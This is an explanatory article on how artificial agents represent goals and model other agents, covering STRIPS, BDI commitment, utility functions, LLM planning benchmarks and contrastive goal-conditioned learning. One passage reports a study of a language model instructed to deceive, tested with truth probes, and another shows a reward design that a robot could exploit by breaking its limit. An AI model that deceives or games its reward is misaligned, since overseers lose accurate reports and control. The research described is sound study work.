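# How artificial agents represent goals as desired states and model other agents as goal-directed

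## Goals, plans, agent models and perspective: the basic concepts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, delivery robots, chess programs and language models operating computers are all agents in this sense. Since the planning programs of the early 1970s, a common way to direct an agent has been to describe the situation it should bring about, called its goal, and let it choose the actions. An agent that shares its surroundings with other agents can also predict what they will do by assuming that they too perceive, have goals and act to achieve them.

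Researchers in planning, machine learning, psychology and philosophy all write about goals and agents, but they sometimes use the same word to mean different things. A small example helps distinguish the terms. A delivery robot works in a building with four rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 4. It wants a parcel to be in room 3 and its battery to be above 20 percent. Here, "wants" means only that the robot's control program picks actions by whether they lead to those results.

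### States and observations

A state describes the environment, or the agent itself, at one moment, in as much detail as the task requires. For this robot, three facts are enough: which of the four rooms the robot is in, where the parcel is (one of the rooms or the robot's tray), and the battery charge in whole percent. That makes 4 × 5 × 101 = 2,020 possible states. *1.5 Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, also includes the agent's beliefs in the state of the world.

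Listing 2,020 states one by one would be tedious. The artint.info textbook section *6.1 Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes its own delivery robot, which carries coffee and mail and has only 64 states. Adding a battery level to a table of those states would still mean changing every one of them, while a description by features (location, parcel, charge) needs only one more feature.

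The robot can learn about the state only through observations, the information it gets from its inputs, which may be partial or wrong. Its camera covers only the room it is in, and its gauge may read 30 when the true charge is 26. So the robot has to keep a belief about the rest of the state. For instance, it may believe that the parcel is in room 2 because the camera last picked it up there, although someone may have moved it since.

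### Goals as sets of states

A goal is a state, or set of states, that the agent acts to bring about or keep. The robot's goal is a set, since it does not matter where the robot ends up or whether the charge is 21 or 100 percent. Of the 2,020 states, 4 × 1 × 80 = 320 satisfy it. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) calls this an equivalence set, meaning that states count as the same for the goal if they differ only in irrelevant variables. According to *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), most work on goal-conditioned learning, which trains one agent to pursue many goals, represents goals as desired states or observations. An abstract aim or a mission with several levels fits this formulation only if someone can translate it into observable states, waypoints or properties that a rule can check.

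The parcel is part of the environment, while the battery is part of the agent. The robot also has to get the parcel to room 3 only once, but has to keep the battery above 20 percent all the time. These differences don't always occur together. A thermostat maintains the temperature of a room, which is outside the thermostat, and a robot that must be fully charged by eight in the morning has to reach a state of its own. When an agent acts to keep an internal variable at a particular value, that value is called the set point. The robot's 20 percent is a looser requirement because it is only a minimum.

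Reaching a goal state and maintaining it require different tests of success. In pole balancing, an example from *A tale of two goals* (2025), the pole must stay upright until the episode ends, so reaching the goal state once is not enough. A maintenance goal therefore applies to a sequence of states, and *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) allows for this by defining a goal as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states. Maintenance goals can also differ in strictness. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance, where a robot refuels after its fuel drops below a threshold, from proactive maintenance, where it prevents the drop.

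### Actions, plans and policies

An action is something the agent can do that may change the state. This robot can move to a neighbouring room, pick the parcel up, put it down, and charge. Each move uses 6 points of battery, each step of charging adds 10, and the other actions use none. The robot is in room 1 beside the charger, with 30 percent battery, and the parcel is in room 2.

The shortest solution is to move, pick up, move and put down, which leaves the parcel in room 3 and the battery at 18 percent. A robot with a reactive battery goal would do this and then head for the charger. A robot with a proactive battery goal has to charge first. One step of charging is not enough, because the robot would deliver the parcel with 28 percent left and return to room 1 with 16. With two steps, it sets out at 50 percent and returns at 26. The battery goal still applies after the parcel goal has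 been met, so the robot has to plan beyond the delivery.

A plan is a sequence of future actions that an agent chooses for its predicted consequences. artint.info's *6.2 Forward Planning* describes a plan as a path through a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions, running from the present state to one that satisfies the goal. A world model is the agent's internal means of predicting what its actions will lead to. Here the arithmetic about moves and charge is the world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use the term for something weaker. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose neural network turns camera images into motor commands. If some simple function can extract the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity, the network contains a world model in their sense, even if nothing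 in it predicts what a left turn would do. The difference matters when someone reports finding a world model inside a network, because a network that represents where things are may still be unable to plan.

A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. If somebody takes the parcel off the tray halfway to room 3, the robot's plan for carrying it there is useless and it needs a new one, whereas a policy that covers every state already specifies what to do next. For a textbook grid of 100 squares with four actions on each, artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes* counts 4 to the power of 100 possible policies, or about 10 to the power of 60. A policy does not have to contain a goal or a prediction. "In room 1 with less than 45 percent, charge" is one line of a policy, and a long enough list of such lines would reproduce the careful robot's behaviour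 exactly, without any planning while it acts.

### Reward and utility

A reward is a number that an agent receives after an action, and the agent learns to increase its reward over time. Any goal of the kind above can be written as a reward of 1 when the next state is in the goal set and 0 otherwise, as *A tale of two goals* does. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome or history, so that any two can be ranked. A common choice is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted: V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1.

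Numerical rewards allow trade-offs that a bare goal does not. Suppose the robot receives 10 for delivery and loses 5 for every action that ends with the battery at or below 20 percent, with γ set at 0.9 and rewards counted only until delivery. The shortest route delivers on the fourth action but runs low on the last two, for a total of −0.4. Charging once first delays delivery to the fifth action and earns 6.56, and charging twice delays it to the sixth and earns 5.90. If the penalty is cut from 5 to 0.4, the shortest route earns 6.67, more than either route that includes charging. The designer may still think of 20 percent as a limit, but a robot trained on those rewards would earn more by breaking it.

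### Modelling another agent

An agent model is one agent's representation of another's observations, beliefs, goals and actions. An agent does not need such a model for everything that moves. Poole and Mackworth, on artint.info, describe single-agent reasoning, in which an agent treats all other agents as part of nature. This is enough for dealing with an automatic door, but not for another case they mention, in which delivery robots compete for power outlets.

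A cleaning robot is in room 2, nearly out of charge. There are chargers in rooms 1 and 4, but a caretaker unplugged the one in room 1 an hour ago. A delivery robot was there and recorded this on its camera. The cleaning robot was elsewhere, and its camera covers only the room it is in, so it still believes that both chargers work. With a complete model of the cleaning robot, the delivery robot can work out which charger will be free. The cleaning robot's goal is to charge, and it drives to the nearest charger it believes is working. It will therefore go to room 1, find that the charger is dead, and then go to room 4. This gives the delivery robot a few minutes to use the charger in room 4 before the cleaning robot arrives.

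If the delivery robot's model of the cleaner leaves out beliefs, the delivery robot has only its own information. It knows the charger in room 1 is dead, so it wrongly predicts that the cleaner will come straight to room 4. Without a goal, the model gives no reason to expect the cleaner at either charger, and a delivery robot that assumes a cleaner is always out to clean will expect it to stay in room 2. If the model leaves out observations, the delivery robot correctly predicts the trip to room 1 but cannot predict that the cleaner's belief will change on arrival, so it expects the cleaner to stay at the dead charger indefinitely. The last part of the model, what the other agent does, covers the actions open to it and how it chooses among them. If the cleaner cannot climb the raised sill at the door of room 4 and the model omits this, the delivery robot will hurry away from the charger there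 even though no other robot can use it.

Psychologists use a broader term, theory of mind, for the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states. An observer can also run an agent model backwards to work out which goal would make the observed actions sensible, a process called inverse planning.

Real agents are not so regular that a model can name their next action with certainty. A standard way to allow for this is the softmax choice rule, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

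P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The parameter β sets how sharply the agent favours the better action. Suppose the cleaner loses one unit of value per move. From room 2, room 1 is one move away and room 4 is two, so the values are −1 and −2. With β = 1, the probability of going to room 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. With β = 0 it is 50 percent, and with β = 3 it is 95 percent. The probability depends only on β and the difference between the values, so with β = 1, values of 10 and 9 also give 73 percent. A difference of three units with β = 1 gives 95 percent, so the rule makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent cares a lot or chooses carefully.

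### Probes and interventions

Anyone can look for the goal in a hand-written control program by reading the code, but a trained neural network holds its information in its internal activity, a mass of numbers that researchers need tools to read. A probe is a small classifier trained to read particular information from that activity, such as which room the parcel is in. If the probe is accurate, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which one part of the internal activity holds a perfect map, but all later computation draws on the other part. A probe would find the map even though it would have no effect. To test whether internal activity causes behaviour, researchers can use an intervention, which is a deliberate change to that activity. For example, they might replace "room 2" with "room 4" in the network's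 record of the parcel and watch where the robot goes.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes, then copied parts of its activity from one picture's run into another's. In the final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90 percent accuracy from the patches that contained shapes, yet swapping the activity at those patches didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but a swap could change the answer from 1 to 2. So a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the answer and miss information that does, at least in one small network tested on images of rectangles.

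Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to deceive when judging statements true or false. When they removed sixteen features (components of the model's internal activity) that affected both a truth probe and the model's answer, 13 percent of the answers flipped. Removing sixteen features that mainly affected the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing sixteen random features flipped 1 percent. On held-out statements, removing the shared features flipped about 12 percent and removing the probe's features about 8.5 percent, so the probe's features also had some effect on the answers.

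The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network may have been using some information even if removing it leaves behaviour unchanged, because a second copy or another pathway can take over. Removal may also be incomplete, or damage something else. For probes, the survey recommends a check with random labels. If a probe learns these nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to fit data.

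### Internal goals, attributed goals and perspective

Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing a given goal explains a system's behaviour. On one view, a goal is an internal state that represents the desired outcome and helps produce the system's actions. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* draws on a psychological definition of this type, in which a goal is a cognitive representation of a future object.

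On the rival view, a goal is a pattern that an observer finds in behaviour, and a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has one yields good predictions. artint.info's *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments* comes close to this view when it calls whether an agent has purposes "a modeling assumption". Its example is a dog, which can be modelled as purposive when it sniffs for drugs and as part of the environment in other applications.

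A perspective is the standpoint from which a system perceives, represents and acts on the world. A description can be egocentric, relative to the agent itself ("two metres ahead"), or allocentric, relative to something outside it ("in room 3"). Grounding is the connection to the world, a body or experience that some people think an internal state needs in order to have meaning.

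## STRIPS: a goal written as a list of facts to be made true

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on a mobile robot called Shakey, named for the way its camera shook when it moved. It was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers, and it could drive between rooms and push large boxes. According to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page, it was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions.

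Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described the robot's planning program, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). Most research on automatic planning over the following decades used the program's way of writing down goals and actions. Researchers have since used planners of this kind to work out which goal another agent is pursuing.

### States, goals and actions

STRIPS stores a state as a set of logical formulas. If the robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c, the set contains ATR(a), AT(B, b) and AT(C, c). Fikes and Nilsson call such a set a "world model", although it only describes a single moment and makes no predictions by itself. The goal is also written as a formula. "Get boxes B and C to location a" becomes AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and". This formula doesn't specify where the robot must end up. A goal can also leave the object unspecified. An earlier technical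 note by Nilsson and Fikes (1970), also called *STRIPS*, gives the example of pushing any box to place b.

An action has three parts. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, its delete list contains the facts that stop being true, and its add list contains the facts that become true. For example, to push an object from m to n, the robot and the object must both be at m. The delete list contains those two facts, and the add list contains the facts that the robot and the object are at n.

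STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts on its two lists. The programmer therefore doesn't have to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged, a difficulty researchers call the frame problem. In an earlier planning system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to supply a rule that objects stay put when the robot drives off, and the system might then have to prove after every drive that box B had not moved.

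To find a plan, STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the facts in the current state. If the proof fails, the unfinished part shows which facts are missing. STRIPS then looks for an action whose add list would supply them and makes that action's preconditions its next goal. Suppose the robot is at a and should be at b. The missing fact is ATR(b), which the action "go from m to b" would add. The action's precondition, that the robot is at m, holds if m is a, so the plan is to go from a to b.

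### The three-block problem

Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. In STRIPS form, the arm needs a single action:

move(x, y, z), which moves block x from y to z

- Preconditions: on(x, y), clear(x), clear(z)
- Delete list: on(x, y), clear(z)
- Add list: on(x, z), clear(y)

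The table always counts as clear, because it has room for any number of blocks. The initial state is on(C, A), on(A, table), on(B, table), clear(B) and clear(C), and the goal is on(A, B) ∧ on(B, C).

Suppose a planner deals with the two goal facts one after the other, starting with A on B. It moves C to the table and A onto B, which makes the first fact true. To put B on C, it then has to take A off B, which makes the first fact false again. If the planner can go back and repair whatever is false, it will finish in five moves, two of them wasted, but if it isn't allowed to undo a finished goal, it is stuck.

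Starting with B on C is worse. Both blocks are clear, so the planner moves B straight onto C. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower. To put A on B, the planner must take B and C off, which undoes the goal it has just achieved. If it repairs the goals in turn as before, it needs seven moves in total.

The problem is known as the Sussman anomaly. In *Progress Report*, Gerald Sussman (1973) described HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged its own block-stacking programs. When HACKER had to build a tower of A on B on C, it wrote a program that put A on B, protected that fact, and then tried to put B on C. This raised an error because clearing B would have broken the protection. HACKER fixed this by swapping the two steps. The swap works if all three blocks start on the table, but if C starts on A, the new program has to break its protection too.

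This plan works:

| Move | Facts deleted | Facts added | Goal facts now true |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | on(C, A) | on(C, table), clear(A) | none |
| B from the table to C | on(B, table), clear(C) | on(B, C) | B on C |
| A from the table to B | on(A, table), clear(B) | on(A, B) | both |

Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* (University of Wisconsin–Madison) that the first and last moves serve the goal of having A on B, while what comes between them serves the goal of having B on C. So a planner has to be able to interrupt its work on one goal fact to achieve another. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) proposed storing a plan as a partial ordering, in which the planner fixes the order of two steps only when it has a reason to. This didn't require changing the goal, which only listed two facts that should both be true at the end. The assumption that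 they could be achieved one after the other came from the planners.

### When an agent keeps a goal and when it drops one

A plan can also fail while the robot is carrying it out. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that Shakey's actions often didn't produce the state STRIPS had predicted. They wrote a monitoring program that worked out which facts the remaining steps depended on at each point in the plan. After every action, it checked whether the goal was true, then whether the facts needed for the last step held, then those needed for the last two steps, and so on. The robot resumed from the first point whose facts all held, and if there was none, STRIPS made a new plan.

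In the three-block example, if A slips from the arm and lands back on the table, B is still on C, so the arm retries the last move. If somebody takes B off C, the arm goes back to the second move. If somebody puts A on B while the arm is idle, the arm has nothing left to do. The monitor does not cover cases where the robot should give up.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems deal with that question directly. These agent programs are based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as partial plans a person is committed to carrying out. An agent may have many desires, some of them incompatible, but it commits to only some of them. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defined an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent may drop it. According to the summary of this theory in *Modeling Rational Agents within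 a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), a "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it cannot. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that another specified condition holds. For example, an arm that is building a tower because a visitor asked for one could stop when the visitor withdraws the request.

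GOAL, a programming language for agents of this type, has a stricter default called blind commitment, under which an agent drops a goal only when it believes it has fully achieved it. If someone has glued B to the table, a fanatical agent that finds this out will give up on the tower, but a blindly committed one will keep the goal indefinitely.

A GOAL program holds two lists of facts, one for what the agent believes and one for what it wants, and its rules compare them. For block stacking, two rules are enough. The agent may move a block onto another if the goal calls for it and everything underneath already stands as the goal requires. It may also move any misplaced block to the table. If the three-block goal includes C on the table, these rules allow only three moves that change anything: C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. The agent finds the three-move solution without searching for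 a plan, because the two rules form a policy that takes the goal as an input. If someone removes B halfway through, B is no longer on C as the goal requires, so the agent puts it back. But once the whole tower stands, the agent deletes the goal, so it will not rebuild the tower if someone later knocks it over.

### What a list of facts leaves out

The goal is satisfied only when every fact on the list is true. If the arm breaks after putting B on C but before finishing the tower, the agent has failed, just as it would have if the arm had never moved. The goal doesn't rank half a tower above no tower, or specify how much risk the agent should accept to place the last block.

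The list also doesn't restrict how the agent makes the facts true. In one of Fikes and Nilsson's tests, the robot had to turn on a light switch high on a wall. STRIPS found a plan in which the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. (The real Shakey could not climb boxes.) The first climb is pointless, but the plan fully satisfies the goal because the switch ends up on.

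A plan can also have side effects that the goal doesn't rule out. If the table also holds a painted tower of D on E, nothing in the three-block goal prevents the planner from taking it apart. A designer can add D on E to the goal, along with every other fact that should be preserved, but this only works for effects the planner can predict. If moving a block smudges the paint and no action has "smudged" on its add list, STRIPS will treat the paint as unchanged.

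The usual remedy is a utility function over histories. A history includes every state and action along the way, so its value can depend on more than the final arrangement. Suppose a finished tower is worth 10 and B on C alone is worth 4, while each move costs 1 and disturbing any other tower costs 8. The three-move plan then scores 7 and the five-move plan 5, and a plan that wrecks D and E scores well below both. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility:

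EU(plan) = Σ P(history | plan) × U(history)

This scoring also accounts for the risk that the last move fails. With B on C after two moves, stopping scores 4 − 2 = 2. If the arm tries to add A and succeeds with probability p, and a failure leaves B on C, its expected score is 7p + 1(1 − p) = 6p + 1. So it should try if p is above 1/6.

### Shah's objection to utility functions

Many researchers go further and define goals in terms of utility, so that an agent is goal-directed if its behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI risk, Rohin Shah (2018) argues that this definition fails to capture the behaviour that people worry about. It excludes nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a function that gives a history the value 1 if every action in it is the one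 the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises that function perfectly. Even an arm that forever moves A onto B and back again therefore counts as goal-directed.

Shah suggests looking at what happens in new situations. For example, one noughts-and-crosses program works out the best move from the rules, and another looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, while the second keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. Assuming that the programs are trying to win therefore predicts how the first plays under the new rules, but not the second. One could say that the second program's goal is to follow the table, but Shah would like to exclude such goals, and admits to not knowing a theoretical way to distinguish them from proper ones.

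Some replies try to narrow what counts as a goal. One commenter suggested that whether an action is good must not depend on how the program represents it, which would rule out Shah's example of an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A. This doesn't obviously rule out "follow this policy". Defining utility only over arrangements of blocks would rule out more, since no ranking of arrangements makes it optimal to keep moving A back and forth, unless it ranks those arrangements equally. But that limit would also rule out a penalty for each move, which was one reason for using histories.

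Other replies accept the point but dispute its importance. One commenter noted that someone had to choose the moves in the lookup table, so a goal was involved in making it. The response was that the program itself need not contain that goal. Another commenter argued that people will deliberately build goal-directed agents because they are useful, and that others will build more to compete. A later post, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), takes a similar position in its title. Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose choices fit no consistent utility function can be led into needless losses, for example by paying to swap A for B, B for C and then C for A.

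The objection seems right about inferring goals from behaviour, because finding a utility function that fits an agent's actions is no evidence that the agent has a goal. But it doesn't apply when a designer writes down a utility function and has the agent compute with it, as in the tower example.

### Ngo's goal-models

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes returning to something closer to a desired state. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo takes the idea from predictive processing, a theory on which beliefs and goals are both models that generate predictions of observations and actions. Since the two have the same form, it makes sense to ask how far apart they are and whether the agent is moving from one towards the other. A utility function, by contrast, scores the present state but does not describe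 a state to aim for.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function can rank practically any two worlds, but usually by simple features, such as how much people consume. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral knows in detail how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to judge sensibly whether a 30 percent chance of one cathedral is better than a 60 percent chance of another. On Ngo's account, such a person keeps correcting course towards a single ideal, like a rocket locked onto a target. This works best near the goal. A school student who wants to run a major company is too far away to steer towards it and has to choose between plans by their chances of success.

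STRIPS already compared the current state with the goal state, and the three-block problem shows how much it matters how the distance between them is measured. It can be measured by the number of goal facts still missing or by the number of moves still needed.

| State | Goal facts missing | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 |
| C moved to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C moved to the table, then B onto C | 1 | 1 |
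| B moved straight onto C | 1 | 4 |
| C moved to the table, then A onto B | 1 | 3 |

An agent that always reduces the number of missing facts will first move B onto C and end up further from its goal than it started. The right first move doesn't reduce that number. Counting the moves left to reach the goal gives the right answer here, but an agent must already have solved the planning problem to know that count. Writing the desired state in the same format as the believed state therefore gives the distance between them a meaning, but doesn't make it easy to measure.

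Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because Ngo does not know what a world model is. Defining it as whatever generates predictions seems to Ngo like defining a parliament as whatever generates laws, which leaves out the interesting question of how the members reach agreement. A world model may consist of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and Ngo has no settled account of how these produce a single prediction. Ngo also concedes that it may be very hard to score how far a given cathedral is from the ideal.

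One warning in the comments comes from decision transformers, networks trained to predict what an agent will do next. Given a desired outcome, such as winning the game, the network outputs the actions it predicts an agent that went on to win would have taken. This works fairly well without any utility function. However, the network doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to cause a win, because it predicts what winners tend to do without modeling cause. A goal-model that is only a prediction could have the same fault.

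### Language models on classical planning problems

Researchers now write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which actions still have preconditions and effects and the goal is still a list of facts. In a PDDL test, a language model receives the available actions, the initial facts and the goal facts in its prompt, and must write a complete plan. A high score shows that the model can work out how to achieve a stated goal, but not whether it would keep pursuing one.

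Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. One domain was Blocksworld, whose block-stacking problems other researchers have used to measure how goal-directed a language model is. The Blocksworld problems in this test had up to 477 blocks. The team also replaced all names with random strings, so that a model could not rely on knowing what "stack" means. A separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved, with three conventional planners at the bottom.

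| System | All 360 | All 360, names scrambled | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 26 | 26 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

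Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best planner, but much of its lead came from two domains whose plans repeat the same pattern. In Rovers, a domain about planetary vehicles, it solved 16 problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners also ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit, whereas the language models need clusters of graphics processors.

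Memory of familiar puzzles explains at most some of the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it regularly recognised Blocksworld and three other domains despite the scrambled names. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 when they had their ordinary names. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This gives the shortest plan for the three-block problem, but it wastes moves whenever part of a tower is already right.

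Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at how short the plans are. Their simplest large problem has 50 blocks and one goal fact, that block 3 is on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Removing each of these ten blocks takes two steps, as does stacking block 3 on block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps. In most of their tests no tower held more than one goal block, so clearing one never interfered with clearing another. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA and a planner that guarantees shortest plans had difficulty at about 25. However, the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, far less than Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

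The team then put two goal blocks in each tower, so that work on one could interfere with work on the other, as in the three-block problem. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58 percent of the problems, but its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. It found the shortest plan for 10 percent of the problems, compared with 21 percent when each tower held one goal block. Even 21 percent is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the model tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision". If 58 percent of the plans were valid and 21 percent were optimal, only about a third of the valid plans were optimal.

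## Single-goal contrastive learning: a goal given as one observed state

STRIPS could plan because programmers had written down what each action does. That is hard to do for a robot arm pushing a peg into a hole, because the result of a small movement depends on friction, grip and angle. An agent can instead learn the effects of its actions by trying them. In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, a person gives the agent one observation of the finished state, such as the sensor readings when the peg is in the hole, and the agent practises until it can reach that state.

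### Policies that take the goal as an input

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s, for one fixed task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy π(a | s, g) also takes the desired state g as input, so a user can change the goal without training a new policy.

In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented an early algorithm for goals that change over time. It outperformed Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, in an artificial test domain. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single function V(s, g) to estimate the long-term reward from any state for any goal. They represented states and goals as separate vectors (lists of numbers), as contrastive methods also do.

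An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal it is given, so it has few successes to learn from. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the agent learn from failed attempts by replacing the original goal with a state the agent did reach. If a robot should have taken a parcel to room 3 but left it in room 2, the learning program can use the attempt as an example of how to take a parcel to room 2.

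Designers also commonly let the agent practise on goals ranging from easy to hard. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave their agent only the hardest goal.

### The algorithm step by step

The method repeats four steps:

1. Give the policy the goal g, let it act for one trial, and store the states and actions.
2. Pick a stored state s and action a, together with a state s_f from later in the same trial. The gap between them is random, and a gap of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, where γ is between 0 and 1. Near futures are therefore more common than distant ones.
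3. Use two neural networks, called encoders, to turn the state-action pair into a vector φ(s, a) and the later state into a vector ψ(s_f). Adjust both networks so that φ(s, a) is closer to the states that followed it than to other states.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions for which φ(s, a) is close to ψ(g).

The measure of closeness is called the critic:

f(s, a, s_f) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If both vectors have length 1, the critic gives 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

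To train the encoders, the program takes a batch of N examples and mixes up the pairs. For each later state, the critic must pick out the state-action pair that came before it:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(φᵢ · ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ · ψᵢ) ]

Here φᵢ is the vector of the i-th state-action pair, ψᵢ is the vector of the state that followed it, and j runs over all N pairs in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right pair, and the loss L falls as this probability rises. For example, with two pairs, a score of 0.8 for the right one and 0.1 for the wrong one gives a probability of 67 percent. (This is a later version of the loss. Liu and colleagues had the critic pick the right future for each pair, and they did not fix the vectors' length.)

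After ideal training, f equals log p(s_f | s, a) − log p(s_f), possibly plus a term that is the same for every action. The log difference measures how much more likely s_f is after taking action a in state s than it is on average. For a fixed goal, the action with the highest score is therefore the one most likely to reach it.

When there is a limited number of actions, the policy is the softmax choice rule:

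π(a | s, g) = exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(g) / τ) / Σₐ′ exp(φ(s, a′) · ψ(g) / τ)

The sum runs over all available actions a′. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is, so 1/τ plays the same role as β in the earlier formula. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a third network learns to pick high-scoring actions for it. This network also trains with other stored states as goals, although the agent collects data only while aiming for g. Liu and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained the network with g as the only goal.

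### Results with a robot arm and a maze

Until the agent first reaches the goal g, no training example contains g, so the critic's scores for it are unreliable. Liu and colleagues therefore initially expected the method to explore badly. They tested it on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and on a spiral maze, and compared it with an agent that moved at random.

| Task | Random trials, none successful | Average trials to first success, single-goal method |
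|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The single-goal agent also did better on all four tasks than an agent that practised on human-chosen goals of varying difficulty. Agents trained with a standard reward-based method rarely reached the goal, even with a hand-written reward for partial progress.

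Long before its first success, the agent learned to move the arm, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well, but they found that it stopped working when they replaced the two encoders with a single network that scored state, action and goal together.

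### Why the agent explores

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. Suppose training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average vector of the states that follow. Then, apart from a constant factor,

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) ]

where sₜ is the state after t steps and E is the average over possible futures. This is the usual formula for a discounted sum of rewards, with ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) in place of the reward. So the agent in effect maximises how similar the states it visits are to the goal, as measured by its own encoder. A state that the encoder wrongly places near the goal will attract the agent just as much as one that really is nearby.

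At the start, the encoder gives all states nearly the same vector, so every state looks like the goal. Similarity to the goal then falls for states the agent visits without finding the goal. Suppose every vector has length 1 and a component of 0.9 in the direction of ψ(g). The dot product of any two is then at least 0.62, so the critic has only the range from 0.62 to 1 to tell states apart. The shared component adds 0.81 to every score, which doesn't help match a state with its past. Because the vectors' length is fixed, they can differ more only if the shared component shrinks, so training shrinks it. The visited states become less similar to the goal, and the agent moves on to states that are still similar to it.

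Once the agent reaches the goal, g starts to appear among the later states in the training examples. Training then moves the representations of state-action pairs on the successful path closer to ψ(g), which gives the agent a path of high similarity to follow next time.

The proof that similarity falls assumes that ψ(g) stays fixed and that the vectors start out in a symmetrical arrangement, which is not quite true in practice. There is no full proof that similarity rises after success, but both effects appeared in experiments.

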